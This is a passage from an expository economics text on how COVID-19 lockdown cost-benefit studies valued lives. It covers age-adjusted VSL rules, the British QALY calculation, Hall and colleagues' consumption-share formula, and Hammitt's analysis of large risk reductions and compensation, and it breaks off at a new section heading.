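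At least one government relied on this misreading of the study. In April 2020, Republican leaders in Montana attacked Governor Steve Bullock over the economic damage from his stay-at-home directives. According to Explore Big Sky's *Bullock and GOP exchange blows over COVID-19 directives* (2020), Bullock defended the directives partly by citing the Wyoming report, which he took to show that distancing would save more than a million lives and do much less damage to the economy. Shogren later showed the governor's claim on a slide headed "(Mis)Interpretation".

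The study probably did not change what Bullock did. He also pointed to falling case numbers, and on 17 April, the day after he answered his critics, he announced that Montana would begin to reopen when the directives expired a week later. The Associated Press (2020) reported that his reasons were two weeks of declining cases and his talks with health experts and business leaders. The study had assumed that distancing would last for the whole outbreak, whereas Montana was about to start reopening.

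There is even less sign that such figures mattered in Washington. When reporters asked Trump what metrics he would use to decide on reopening, he pointed to his head. Shogren, who had served on the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, assumed that government economists were doing similar work, but told Chemnick that whether it "bubbles up to the top is another matter". Mulligan doubted that anyone was doing the calculation. He expected politicians to learn of the costs through phone calls from people who wanted their businesses and schools open.

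## Recalculating the benefits when most of the dead are old

By the end of May 2020, official US figures showed 88,243 deaths from COVID-19. About 81% of the dead were 65 or older, and a third were at least 85. An analyst who multiplies these deaths by the standard VSL applies the price workers put on risk to people who had mostly retired long ago. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren compared three ways of handling age in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, which they circulated as a draft in June 2020 and published in *Risk Analysis* in 2021. Shogren had also worked on the Wyoming study, so he was partly testing his own team's result.

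### Three rules for valuing a death

Under a flat rule, every death counts the same. The team used the US health department's central estimate of the value of a statistical life (VSL), $10.63 million in 2019 dollars.

Under a life-year rule, each remaining year of life has the same value, the VSLY. The team assumed that $10.63 million was the right value for the life of a 40-year-old, the average age in the studies behind that figure. With future years discounted at 3%, a 40-year-old has the equivalent of about 23 years left, so each year is worth $455,484, whatever the person's age.

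Under a middle-age-peak rule, the VSL rises through early adulthood, peaks in the forties and then falls, which economists call an inverse U. The team took the curve's shape from a 2008 study of American wages by Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi, and scaled it so that the VSL of a 40-year-old was again $10.63 million. The study covered only ages 18 to 62. The team used the value for a 62-year-old for everyone older, because they didn't know whether the curve kept falling.

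| Age at death | Flat rule | Life-year rule | Middle-age peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | $10.63 million | $12.64 million | $5.38 million |
| 35–44 | $10.63 million | $10.63 million | $10.63 million |
| 55–64 | $10.63 million | $7.54 million | $8.15 million |
| 75–84 | $10.63 million | $3.72 million | $8.15 million |
| 85 and over | $10.63 million | $2.03 million | $8.15 million |
| Average COVID-19 death | $10.63 million | $4.47 million | $8.31 million |

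These averages come from the June draft. In a later essay for The Regulatory Review, Robinson rounds the first two and gives $8.5 million for the last, a difference too small to change any of the comparisons below.

The life-year and middle-age-peak rules disagree about the young as well as the old. Under the life-year rule, the death of a 20-year-old counts for about six times as much as the death of someone over 85, while under the middle-age-peak rule it counts for a third less, because young workers accept risk for relatively little extra pay. The wage data therefore don't support lowering the value for older people on the grounds that they have less time left.

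### The Wyoming result under each rule

The Wyoming study estimated that distancing would save 1.24 million lives at a cost of $7.2 trillion. Robinson and colleagues recalculated the benefits as $13.16 trillion under the flat rule, $10.30 trillion under the middle-age-peak rule and $5.54 trillion under the life-year rule. The benefits are well above the cost under the first two rules, but about $1.7 trillion below it under the life-year rule.

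The two-to-one result in favor of distancing depends on which of two curves is used. Aldy and Viscusi fitted both to the same wage data. The first compares workers of different ages, peaks at 39 and gives an average of $4.18 million per COVID-19 death. The second also adjusts for year of birth, since people born at different times can expect different lifetime incomes. It peaks at 46, falls more gently and gives the $8.31 million average. Robinson and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the adjusted curve, but with the simpler one the 1.24 million lives are worth only about $5.2 trillion, and distancing again fails the cost-benefit test.

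The Chicago estimate is similarly sensitive to the valuation rule. Greenstone and Nigam's 1.76 million saved lives are worth $18.72 trillion under the flat rule, $14.64 trillion under the middle-age-peak rule and $7.88 trillion under the life-year rule. The last figure is nearly the same as the $7.94 trillion Greenstone and Nigam calculated using their own age curve, which also peaks but falls much further in old age than the one Robinson and colleagues used.

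For some studies, the choice of rule does not change the conclusion. Robinson and colleagues also examined a model by Daron Acemoglu and three other economists, in which a uniform lockdown saves 8.7 million lives and costs $2.15 trillion in output, or about $250,000 per life. The benefits are at least $39 trillion under every rule, far more than the cost. The price of a life hardly matters in this model because the assumed epidemic is so deadly. The number of lives saved is about four times the death toll that Imperial projected for the United States with no controls.

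### What is known about the VSL after 65

How much people will pay to reduce their risk of death depends on how many years they have left and what else they could do with the money. Having fewer years to protect may reduce the amount, but a retired person with savings and little time to spend them may part with $1,000 more easily than a 35-year-old parent with a mortgage. Similarly, a sick person may gain less from surviving but may also have fewer other ways to enjoy the money. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether the VSL rises or falls in old age, and it gives no reason to expect that each remaining year has the same value.

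Studies of older people also disagree about how the VSL changes with age. Robinson and colleagues cite research on workers over 50 and their spouses in which the VSL stays constant or increases with age. In a simulation based on a survey of American adults of all ages, it rose and then fell. Other surveys that included older people found either no statistically significant relationship with age or a decline, and the size and pattern of the decline varied. The researchers concluded that there was "substantial uncertainty" about the VSL in the age group where most of the deaths occurred.

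Death certificates listed more than one cause for 93% of the COVID-19 deaths, but for simplicity the team assumed that these people would otherwise have lived as long as anyone else their age. If their other health problems would have shortened their lives, the life-year rule should give a figure below $4.47 million.

Other features of the disease could increase the value. Some research suggests that people will pay up to twice as much to avoid risks that they dread, don't understand or can't control. A premium of only 31% would raise the life-year average to the Wyoming study's break-even VSL of $5.85 million. An article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, cites premiums of about 21% for cancer deaths and, in one estimate, 435% for SARS. With so little evidence about COVID-19 itself, the article recommends keeping to the population average.

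### The "senior discount" of 2003

The US government had tried a lower value for older people before. In its 2003 analysis of the Clear Skies Initiative, a proposal to regulate air emissions from power plants, EPA cut the VSL for people aged 65 and over by 37%. The public and organisations for older people such as AARP attacked the agency. Viscusi, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, described a "political firestorm", with headlines such as "Seniors on Sale, 37% off". EPA dropped the discount, though Zingales still used it in March 2020.

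Even that discount would not have changed the Wyoming result. If the older people who make up 81% of the lives saved are valued at $6.3 million each and everyone else at $10 million, the average is about $7 million and the total about $8.7 trillion, which is still more than the cost. The value assigned to older people's lives would have to fall by considerably more than a third before the costs of distancing exceeded its benefits.

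Robinson attributes part of the opposition to people misreading the VSL as the government's price for a life. But the critics of 2003 were right that a lower VSL makes rules that mainly protect older people less likely to pass, however people interpret the number. Robinson accepts that the question of who gains and who loses remains even when people read the VSL correctly. Most federal agencies still make no adjustment for age, and the health department recommends one only as a sensitivity analysis, when the people affected are mainly very old or very young.

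### Viscusi's case for a single price

Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University whose VSL estimates US agencies draw on, defended the flat rule during the pandemic. His *Economic lessons for COVID‐19 pandemic policies* (2021) put the cost of American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 at $3.9 trillion, or roughly 356,000 deaths multiplied by a VSL of $11 million. This figure measures the harm the virus did despite everyone's precautions, so it can't be compared with the cost of a lockdown as the Wyoming study's $12.4 trillion can. His later *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* raised the 2020 figure to $4.1 trillion and put the total to the end of 2022 at $12.7 trillion.

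He also calculated the effect of adjusting for age. Valuing life-years lowers the VSL of an 85-year-old from $11 million to $3 million, according to the passages that Conversable Economist quotes. Preventing the average COVID-19 death is then worth $6.3 million, or $5.2 million if the yearly values are discounted at 3%. Whether the Wyoming policy passes the cost-benefit test depends on that discounting. Its benefits are worth $7.8 trillion without discounting, which is enough to pass, but about $6.4 trillion with it, which is not.

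Viscusi did not recommend the adjustment, partly because the same reasoning would apply to income. Poorer people accept risks for less money, so an analyst who sets each group's VSL by its own willingness to pay would also have to lower the value for grocery workers, delivery drivers and others who had to keep going to work in 2020. Viscusi thought the public was unlikely to support this. If fairness rules out adjusting for income, it is hard to see why willingness to pay should settle the question for age.

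He favours what he calls "equitable risk tradeoffs", in which government should be willing to spend up to the same amount to avert one expected death in any group, even if the groups end up facing different levels of risk. Suppose two programmes each avert one death for $8 million, the first among people in their thirties and the second among people in their eighties. Both go ahead with a common VSL of $11 million, but only the first does with an age-adjusted VSL of $3 million for the oldest.

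The choice also affects preparation for the next pandemic. Viscusi estimated that keeping a spare ventilator, with the staff to run it, would cost about $100,000 a year, and argued that a reserve would pay for itself even if the annual chance of a pandemic were about 1 in 100. To break even at those odds, a ventilator has to save $10 million worth of lives when the pandemic comes, which means one life if each is valued at $11 million, or two if each is valued at $5.2 million.

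He also doubted that the flat rule overstates the total harm, because it leaves out people who fell ill and survived. Counting them raises his US total for 2020 to between $5.5 trillion and $5.9 trillion, so an analyst who adjusts for age but ignores illness makes only the correction that lowers the total. He suggested that including illness might offset the entire age adjustment.

Viscusi's argument is stronger as a claim about fairness than as one about economics. By his own account, what people would pay for safety varies with age and income, so using one value for everyone overrides some of their preferences. The *Regulation* article makes the stronger claim that there is "no economic rationale" for discounting older people's lives if their valuations do not plummet with age, but studies of people over 65 have not established that this condition holds.

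Critics of a flat VSL reply that health policies produce time alive, so analysts should count how much. A flat VSL assigns the same value to saving someone with five years to live as to saving someone with fifty, even if both people would rather have fifty years than five. Some ethicists also give the young priority because older people have already had many years of life. *Living with COVID-19* (Miles, Stedman and Heald, 2020) measured the benefits of the British lockdown by the length and quality of life.

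### The British calculation

David Miles, an economist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors from health research measured benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. NICE, the body that advises the British health service on which treatments to fund, generally expects a treatment to cost no more than £30,000 for each QALY it adds. Miles and his colleagues applied the same limit to the lockdown.

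In a summary for VoxEU, Miles set out a case that he had deliberately tilted towards the lockdown. It starts from Imperial's projection of about 500,000 British deaths if nobody changed their behaviour, which he called "wildly unlikely". Subtracting the 60,000 excess deaths that had occurred leaves 440,000 lives saved. From the ages of those who had died, he estimated that each person saved would gain about ten years, and he counted these as ten QALYs even though many would have been in poor health. The benefit is

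440,000 × 10 × £30,000 = £132 billion

For the cost, he counted only the output lost in 2020, which official forecasts put at 13% to 14% of GDP. He attributed two-thirds of this to the lockdown, reasoning that people would have cut back anyway, and got about £200 billion. That figure leaves out later losses, missed schooling and missed medical care, although referrals for cancer investigations had fallen by 70% in April. Even so, the lockdown's costs exceeded its benefits by £68 billion, and the gap was larger in the other cases the team tried. They concluded that Britain should replace general restrictions with measures aimed at the people most at risk.

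The inputs are mostly generous to the lockdown, as Miles intended, but the price per life is so low that a lockdown costing £200 billion could not have passed the cost-benefit test, however well it worked. At £300,000 per life, it would have had to save about 667,000 people, more than Imperial expected to die if nobody did anything.

### Counting years and lowering the price

The British method departs from the flat VSL in two ways. It counts the years that each person gains, and it puts a much lower price on each year than American analysts do. Miles himself supplied the numbers needed to separate the two effects. He noted that a US VSL of $10 million, spread over 50 remaining years, comes to $200,000 per year, or about five times the NICE figure. In pounds that is roughly £150,000 per year and £7.5 million per life. Applying each step to the same 440,000 lives gives these results:

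| How each life is valued | Value per life | Total benefit | Benefit minus £200 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US VSL, the same at every age | £7.5 million | £3.3 trillion | +£3.1 trillion |
| Ten years at the US price per year | £1.5 million | £660 billion | +£460 billion |
| Ten years at £60,000 | £600,000 | £264 billion | +£64 billion |
| Ten years at NICE's £30,000 | £300,000 | £132 billion | −£68 billion |

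Counting years of life instead of lives divides the benefit by five, and using the lower price per year divides it by five again. The lockdown's cost exceeds its benefit only when the lower price is used. The American price is probably too high for Britain, where incomes are lower. In *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, Viscusi put the British VSL at $8.8 million, about a quarter below his US figure. Reducing the £660 billion benefit by a quarter still leaves about £500 billion, or two and a half times the cost.

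In the Wyoming study, by contrast, counting years of life was enough on its own to reverse the result, because each life cost more to save. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, which compares such studies, gives a cost of about $5.8 million per life in the Wyoming study and £454,000 (about $600,000 by Miles's rough conversion) in Miles and colleagues' paper. The American policy originally passed its cost-benefit test, while the British lockdown failed despite saving lives at around a tenth of the cost. Much of the cost gap arises because the Wyoming team counted 30 years of lost output, while the British calculation counted less than one.

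The British verdict therefore depends on whether £30,000 is the right price for a QALY. In the favourable case above, the lockdown breaks even at about £45,000. Miles acknowledged that £60,000 was also in common use in Britain, and thought two or three times the NICE figure might be reasonable. He also wrote that the lockdown would probably fail even at three times the NICE figure. But in the favourable case, £90,000 per QALY makes the benefits £396 billion, about twice the cost. At the same cost, his claim holds only if the lockdown saved fewer than about 220,000 people. Miles may well have believed this, since he thought people would have taken many precautions without an order, but then the verdict depends on the number of lives saved as well as the price of a QALY.

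Miles defended the low price by pointing out that the health service uses £30,000 when it decides on treatments for cancer, heart disease and dementia. He saw no reason to treat COVID-19 differently. He was responding in part to the economist Richard Layard and colleagues, who had valued a year of life at £750,000. Miles argued that if that figure were right, Britain should be spending a huge share of its GDP on health, and he asked why neither voters nor private patients had ever chosen to spend that much.

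This is a reasonable challenge to £750,000, but it doesn't show that £30,000 is the right figure. NICE's limit is a rule for spending a health budget that Parliament has already fixed, and most of the lockdown's cost fell outside that budget, on businesses and workers. A higher value for a year of life also doesn't always imply a much larger health service. That depends on how many more years of life extra spending could buy, and at what cost.

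In *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, Kent (2020), an applied mathematician at Cambridge, pointed out that NICE doesn't always keep to £30,000 per QALY. It allows up to £50,000 for treatments at the end of life and up to £300,000 for very rare diseases. Using the end-of-life limit would raise the benefit in Miles's favourable case to £220 billion and reverse the result. Kent was cautious about the £300,000 limit, since the health service may be able to afford it only because so few patients have those diseases.

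### What happens after thirteen weeks

Kent objected mainly to another part of the paper, in which Miles and colleagues compared keeping the lockdown for 13 more weeks from mid-June with easing it. Under continued lockdown, deaths fell by 30% a week and reached 13 in the last week. In the worst of the three easing scenarios, they rose by 15% a week and reached 7,572. The calculation counted only deaths during those 13 weeks, so it left out the benefit of ending with a nearly extinct epidemic rather than one close to its April peak.

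Miles and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that the lockdown might not leave the country better off. Because fewer people would have caught the virus, more would still be susceptible when the restrictions ended, and without a vaccine the next wave would be worse. Kent agreed that this was possible, but he thought it unreasonable to give no weight to the chance of a vaccine or better treatment, especially when doctors had already learned by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among some patients. The delay had some value, though nobody could say how much, and Britain began vaccinating that December.

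He then extended the calculation by another 13 weeks. If the epidemic went on growing at 15% a week from mid-September, waiting to impose a lockdown would lead to about 282,500 more deaths than imposing one at once. At £300,000 per life, preventing those deaths is worth about £84 billion, which is less than the £200 billion cost of a lockdown, so the calculation still favours easing. At three times the NICE price, which Miles had been willing to consider, preventing them is worth more than £250 billion, and the calculation favours a lockdown. Kent also showed that the method can give contradictory answers. An analyst who decides each week whether to lock down for the next seven days may choose to stay open every time, while one who applies the same prices to the whole period at the start may choose to lock down throughout.

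The paper also left out people who became seriously ill and survived, although QALYs are designed to count years of poor health. Kent thought the survivors' losses were uncertain but plausibly at least as large as those from deaths. If they were equal, the benefit in Miles's favourable case would double to £264 billion and exceed the cost of the lockdown, even at £30,000 per QALY.

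## Why the price per unit of risk falls when the risk is large

Even with a lower value for older people's lives, the formula still uses the same price per unit of risk, however large the risk. At a constant price, someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $100,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 100. Few people could find $100,000 in a year, and paying the last $1,000 of it would reduce their comfort far more than paying the first.

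Preventing the deaths in the Imperial projection, about 7 for every 1,000 Americans, would be a non-marginal risk reduction, meaning one so large that paying for it changes how much a person values money. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* acknowledges that most Americans faced a larger risk from COVID-19 than the people in many VSL studies, but it uses a constant VSL of $11.3 million, citing a lack of consensus about how to adjust for larger risks.

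### From a death rate to a share of consumption

Hall and colleagues asked what share of one year's consumption a society should give up to avoid all the deaths from the epidemic. They answered with a utilitarian social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's expected lifetime wellbeing. In their model, everyone consumes the same amount *c* each year and gets wellbeing, or utility, of *u*(*c*) from it.

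The epidemic raises the average chance of dying by δ, and each victim loses *LE* years of life. If future years count as much as the present one, the expected loss per person is δ × *LE* × *u*(*c*). Giving up a share α of this year's consumption also costs utility, and the most that society should give up is the share at which the two losses are equal:

*u*(*c*) − *u*((1 − α)*c*) = δ × *LE* × *u*(*c*)

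For a small cut, the left side is close to α × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing both sides by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

α ≈ δ × *v* × *LE*

Here *v* is *u*(*c*) divided by *c* × *u*′(*c*), which is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

For δ, Hall and colleagues applied Imperial's death rates by age to the US population, which gave an average of 1.1% of those infected, and assumed that 75% of people would catch the virus. The result is 0.81%. For *v*, they divided EPA's $7.4 million (in 2006 dollars) by 40 remaining years of life to get $185,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumed in 2006. Victims lose 14.5 years on average, so

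0.0081 × 6 × 14.5 = 0.705

Under the formula, society should give up 70.5% of a year's consumption. The formula multiplies three inputs, so a 10% error in any of them changes the answer by 10%. The answer is 58.7% if a year of life is worth five years of consumption, and 82.2% if it is worth seven. The death rate was the least certain input. A survey of infections in Indiana suggested a rate of 0.44% instead of 0.81%, which lowers the answer to 38.4%.

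### How 70% becomes 41%

The approximation treats the last dollar given up as no more painful than the first. That is harmless for a cut of 1% or 2%, but it can't be right for a cut of 70%. Hall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with diminishing marginal utility, using the function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant *ū* sets how much people value being alive, and γ sets how fast the harm from a cut in consumption grows as the cut gets larger. The paper uses γ = 2, which makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to someone whose consumption has halved.

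With γ = 2, the function simplifies to *ū* − 1/*c*. If people keep a share λ of their consumption, they lose 1/(λ*c*) − 1/*c* of utility. Dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*), which is now 1/*c*, leaves 1/λ − 1. This must equal the straight-line answer α, so

λ = 1 / (1 + α)

With α at 0.705, people keep 1/1.705, or 58.7%, of their consumption and give up 41.3%. At the lower death rate they give up 27.7% instead of 38.4%. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in April 2020 in Marginal Revolution's *Trading off consumption vs. covid-19 deaths*, gave a baseline answer of 26%.

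The paper reports results only for γ = 2, but its general formula also covers other values:

| Death rate | Straight line | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81% | 70.5% | 50.6% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| 0.44% | 38.4% | 31.9% | 27.7% | 24.8% |

Allowing for any diminishing marginal utility accounts for most of the correction, and the exact value of γ matters less, particularly at the lower death rate. A rule of thumb for γ = 2 is that the average price per unit of risk falls by the same percentage as consumption, so the correction is 2% for a risk worth 2% of a year's consumption and 41% for a risk worth 41%.

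A falling price also means that preventing two groups of deaths together is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Hall and colleagues attribute 23 of the 41 percentage points to victims under 65, because society would give up 22.9% of consumption to prevent those deaths alone. By the same formula, it would give up 29% to prevent only the deaths of people aged 65 and over, so the separate values total 52 points, not 41. Preventing the younger deaths is worth 23 points if society pays for that first, but only 12 if it has already paid to prevent the older deaths.

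Córdoba, Ripoll and Yang criticised the utility function itself in *The Full Recession* (2020). If a year of life is worth five years of consumption to an average person, the function makes it worth only two to someone who consumes half as much, and nothing to someone who consumes a sixth as much. They argue that the evidence doesn't support such a steep fall. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 41%, because Hall and colleagues gave everyone the same consumption and cut it for only one year. It would matter more if an analyst used the function to compare rich and poor people.

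### Spreading the loss over several years

The 41% figure assumes that society makes the whole sacrifice in a single year. Hall and colleagues noted that it might be better to cut investment as well and spread the lost consumption over time, which they expected to give a figure between 41.3% and 70.5%.

The total people should give up rises when they can spread the loss over more years, because the first cuts in any year are the least painful. If they divide the loss equally over *n* years, with no interest, the total as a share of one year's consumption is α / (1 + α/*n*). This comes to 52% over two years, 62% over five and 66% over ten. Over five years, the loss is about 12% of consumption each year, which is small enough that the straight-line approximation is nearly right. Governments can spread the loss by borrowing, as Hammitt (2020) points out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time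 of COVID-19*, although a country as a whole can do so only by investing less or borrowing from abroad.

The University of Wyoming result depends heavily on how quickly Americans would have to pay. The team values the lives saved at $12.4 trillion, about 84% of a year's US consumption. If Americans had to pay the full amount in one year, the formula with γ = 2 would reduce that value to $6.7 trillion, less than the $7.2 trillion cost of distancing. If they spread the payments evenly over 30 years, it would still be about $12.1 trillion. The larger figure is the better match because the team's costs extend over 30 years, with only about a tenth of them in the first. The team's use of a constant price therefore matters less than the one-year figure suggests.

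### Hammitt's household with $60,000

Hammitt started with one person buying safety for herself. She has wealth *w* and a chance *s* of surviving the year. Her VSL is the utility she gains by surviving, divided by the expected utility of the money she gives up.

As a person buys more safety, her VSL falls for two reasons. She becomes more likely to be alive to need her money, which economists call the dead-anyway effect, and she becomes poorer. The dead-anyway effect is small for a healthy person, lowering her VSL by at most 1% when her chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having less money. Its size depends on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL changes when wealth changes by 1%.

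If the elasticity is 1 and she gets no benefit from leaving money to heirs, the wealth she has left after paying as much as she is willing to for a risk reduction δ is

*w*(δ) = *w*₀ / (1 + δ/*s*₀)^(*s*₀*V*₀/*w*₀)

*V*₀ is her VSL at the start, *s*₀ is her initial chance of survival and *w*₀ is her initial wealth. Hammitt used $10 million, 0.99 and $60,000, which is roughly the median income of a US household. For a 1 in 100 cut in her risk of death, the exponent is 165 and the denominator is 5.25, so she keeps about $11,400 and pays about $48,600.

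| Risk removed | Payment at a constant price | Payment, elasticity 1 | Average price per unit of risk, elasticity 1 | Payment, elasticity 3 | Payment, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $9.9 million | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $4.9 million | $31,100 | $15,900 |

The $4.9 million is an average over the whole reduction. By the time she has only $11,400 left, her VSL has fallen to about $1.9 million.

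Hammitt doubted the last row. He could imagine a household with an income of $60,000 spending $9,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000, but found it implausible that the same household would spend $48,600 to remove a risk of 1 in 100. That would leave $11,400, which would not cover its housing. American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, $9,400 on transport and $7,200 on food.

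A higher elasticity would lower the payment, but a large reduction would require an elasticity far higher than the evidence suggests. Surveys usually find an elasticity below 1, and reviews of wage studies put it between about 0.5 and 1. A few studies find higher values, up to 3.0 in a comparison of surveys from Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016. Even at an elasticity of 3, the household would spend more than half its money, and the payment would drop to about a quarter only at 10.

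Hammitt suggested that people may set aside part of their income for safety and refuse to spend the rest on it, a habit called mental accounting. If that part is 20%, this household would never pay more than $12,000, however large the risk, and the average price for a cut of 1 in 100 could not exceed $1.2 million per statistical life. Alternatively, the model may be right, and people would spend nearly everything they have to stay alive.

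Some evidence points to the second explanation. Hammitt cites a survey in which Americans imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of curing them and of leaving them solvent. On average, respondents valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. The largest group, about 31%, did not care about solvency. But another 11% illogically preferred a cure or solvency alone to having both. Choices about an imagined fatal disease are also weak evidence of what a healthy person would pay to avoid a 1% risk. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the risk reductions described in ordinary surveys may be too small to mean anything to respondents.

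### How far a constant price misleads

In Hammitt's example, a whole household's money is available to reduce one person's risk. If both members of a couple faced the risk, each would have only $30,000. At the other extreme, a household might draw on all its wealth, and the US median is about $95,000 including the home. For a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, his formula gives a payment of $8,500 with $30,000 available and $9,500 with $95,000. For a reduction of 1 in 100, the payments are $28,900 and $61,700.

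At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a constant price of $10 million overstates the payment only modestly, and the result hardly depends on how much money the analyst assumes people have. At 1 in 100, the payment is between 30% and 60% of the $100,000 that a constant price implies, and it depends mainly on how much people own. The Imperial projection lies between these cases, at 7 in 1,000. A person with $60,000 would pay about $41,200 to avoid that risk, or $5.9 million per unit of risk. Charles Jones, one of Hall's co-authors, later applied the same correction to a 1% risk from AI.

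Many individual decisions carry much smaller risks than the epidemic as a whole. Hammitt notes that reopening schools or one type of business may change people's risk so little that the ordinary VSL is accurate. An analyst still can't value twenty such measures separately at the ordinary VSL and add up the results, because together they would reduce risk by a large amount.

Dread may raise the price, and so may ambiguity, since people dislike risks whose probabilities nobody knows. In a survey in Taiwan at the height of the 2003 SARS epidemic, the VSL was between $3 million and $12 million, roughly 1.5 to 6 times earlier estimates there for fatal lung diseases caused by air pollution. Hammitt thought that doubling the VSL could be defensible, though the evidence conflicts and people surveyed during an epidemic may be panicking. Lost income lowers the price, mainly if the loss lasts.

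Doubling the VSL also raises the payment by a much smaller proportion when the risk is large. In Hammitt's example, the payment for a 1 in 1,000 cut in risk rises from $9,210 to about $17,000. For a 1 in 100 cut, it rises only from $48,600 to $57,800, because the household has almost nothing left to spend.

### The effect on the best policy

The University of Wyoming researchers later dropped the constant price. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* (Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues, 2023) notes that, at that price, a person with an income of $70,000 would pay $100,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 100. With diminishing marginal utility, the person would pay 76% of their income if γ is 1 and 49% if γ is 3.

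They then searched for the level and duration of distancing with the largest net benefit, first with a constant VSL and then with γ = 1. Without controls, the epidemic in their model kills 0.894% of the population.

| | Constant VSL | Diminishing VSL (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each person's contacts | 39% | 19% |
| Duration | 334 days | 141 days |
| Share of population that dies | 0.023% | 0.687% |
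| Net benefit, as a share of annual GDP | 45% | 10% |

In a country of 330 million, about 76,000 people would die under the first policy and about 2.3 million under the second. The correction changes the recommendation from suppressing the epidemic to slowing it slightly. Newbold and colleagues concluded that modest uncertainty about a few inputs, including γ, can make it unclear which strategy to pursue. In both cases, regular testing with isolation of people who tested positive had a larger net benefit than distancing.

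Their correction is probably too strong, for the same reason that applied to the 41%. The model deducts the whole payment from the first year's income, although more than half of the milder policy's cost comes during the economic recovery, which takes about five years. People who could spread the payment over those years would be willing to pay more, and a stricter policy might then be worthwhile.

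### When a few people bear most of the risk

Because the price per unit of risk falls as the risk grows, people will pay less in total to remove a risk concentrated on a few of them than one spread evenly, even if the average risk is the same. In Hammitt's example, ten people who each remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 would pay $92,100 between them. If one of the ten bears the whole risk, she would pay $48,600 to remove it and the others would pay nothing. The expected number of deaths averted is the same, but the total willingness to pay falls by almost half. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prove that the total falls whenever people start with the same risk and then learn that some of them will benefit more than others.

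The risk of death from COVID-19 was concentrated among older people. Hammitt calculated that 2.2 million deaths would mean a risk of 2 in 100 if all of them were among Americans aged 65 and over, but he counted about 100 million people in that group. The real number was nearer 55 million, which makes the risk 4 in 100.

Córdoba and colleagues estimated what people of different ages would give up to avoid 1.9 million deaths. The average 25-year-old would give up 5% of a year's consumption, the average 45-year-old 23%, the average 60-year-old 80%, and people over 65 more than 90%. The average across all ages is 41.2%. This matches Hall and colleagues' figure by coincidence, because the two estimates use different death tolls and utility functions. The median voter, aged 46, would give up 22.7%.

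Hall and colleagues' 41% therefore differs from a sum of individual payments. Under their social welfare function, everyone gives up 41%, including 25-year-olds who would pay only 5% for their own safety. Older people's lives add more to the total under this rule because the young help pay for them. Benefit-cost analysis counts only what each person would pay for herself, so the savings of the people most at risk limit the total.

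### Payment and compensation

An analyst could ask how much money people would need to receive before they agreed to bear a risk, instead of how much they would pay to be rid of it. People's wealth limits how much they can pay, but not how much compensation they can demand.

Hammitt's formula covers both cases, because δ can be negative. For the same person with $60,000 and an elasticity of 1, it gives these amounts:

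| Change in this year's risk of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $260,000 |

For small risks the two amounts are nearly equal, so economists can estimate the VSL from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs and use it as a measure of what people would pay for safety. At a risk of 1 in 100, the compensation is more than five times the payment. For an added risk of 1 in 10, the formula gives $2.6 trillion, more than anyone could offer her. With an elasticity of 3, no amount of money would be enough even at 1 in 100.

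Hall and colleagues' utility function produces a similar gap. People who would give up 41% of a year's consumption to avoid the epidemic would need an extra 239% to accept it. If the epidemic were about one and a half times as deadly, no amount of extra consumption would compensate them.

The choice between the two measures depends partly on what people are entitled to. If the virus is a natural hazard and the government offers protection from it, what people would pay for that protection is a reasonable measure. If people have a right not to be exposed, and an employer or a government wants to send them back to crowded workplaces, the compensation they would accept is the more natural measure. The main calculations of 2020 valued deaths using what people would pay for protection.

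Compensation can also make benefit-cost analysis give different answers about the same deaths. Hammitt and Treich illustrate this with a simplified person who values money in proportion to its amount and gets nothing from leaving it to heirs. If her chance of survival is *p* and her wealth *w*, she needs compensation of

*C*(*x*) = *xw* / (*p* − *x*)

to accept an added risk *x*. As *x* approaches *p*, her death becomes certain and the amount becomes infinite.

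Suppose two such people each have $60,000 and would otherwise be sure to survive. A project would pay each of them $25,000 but expose one of them, not yet chosen, to a 50% risk of death. Each faces a 25% risk and needs $20,000 to accept it, so the project passes. Once they learn who faces the 50% risk, that person needs $60,000 and the other needs nothing. The average is now $30,000, which is more than the project pays each of them, so it fails. The philosopher John Broome raised this paradox in 1978. A social welfare function that averages the two people's expected utilities avoids the paradox because it approves the project whether or not they know which of them is in danger.

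## Separating the effects of lockdown orders from those of the epidemic

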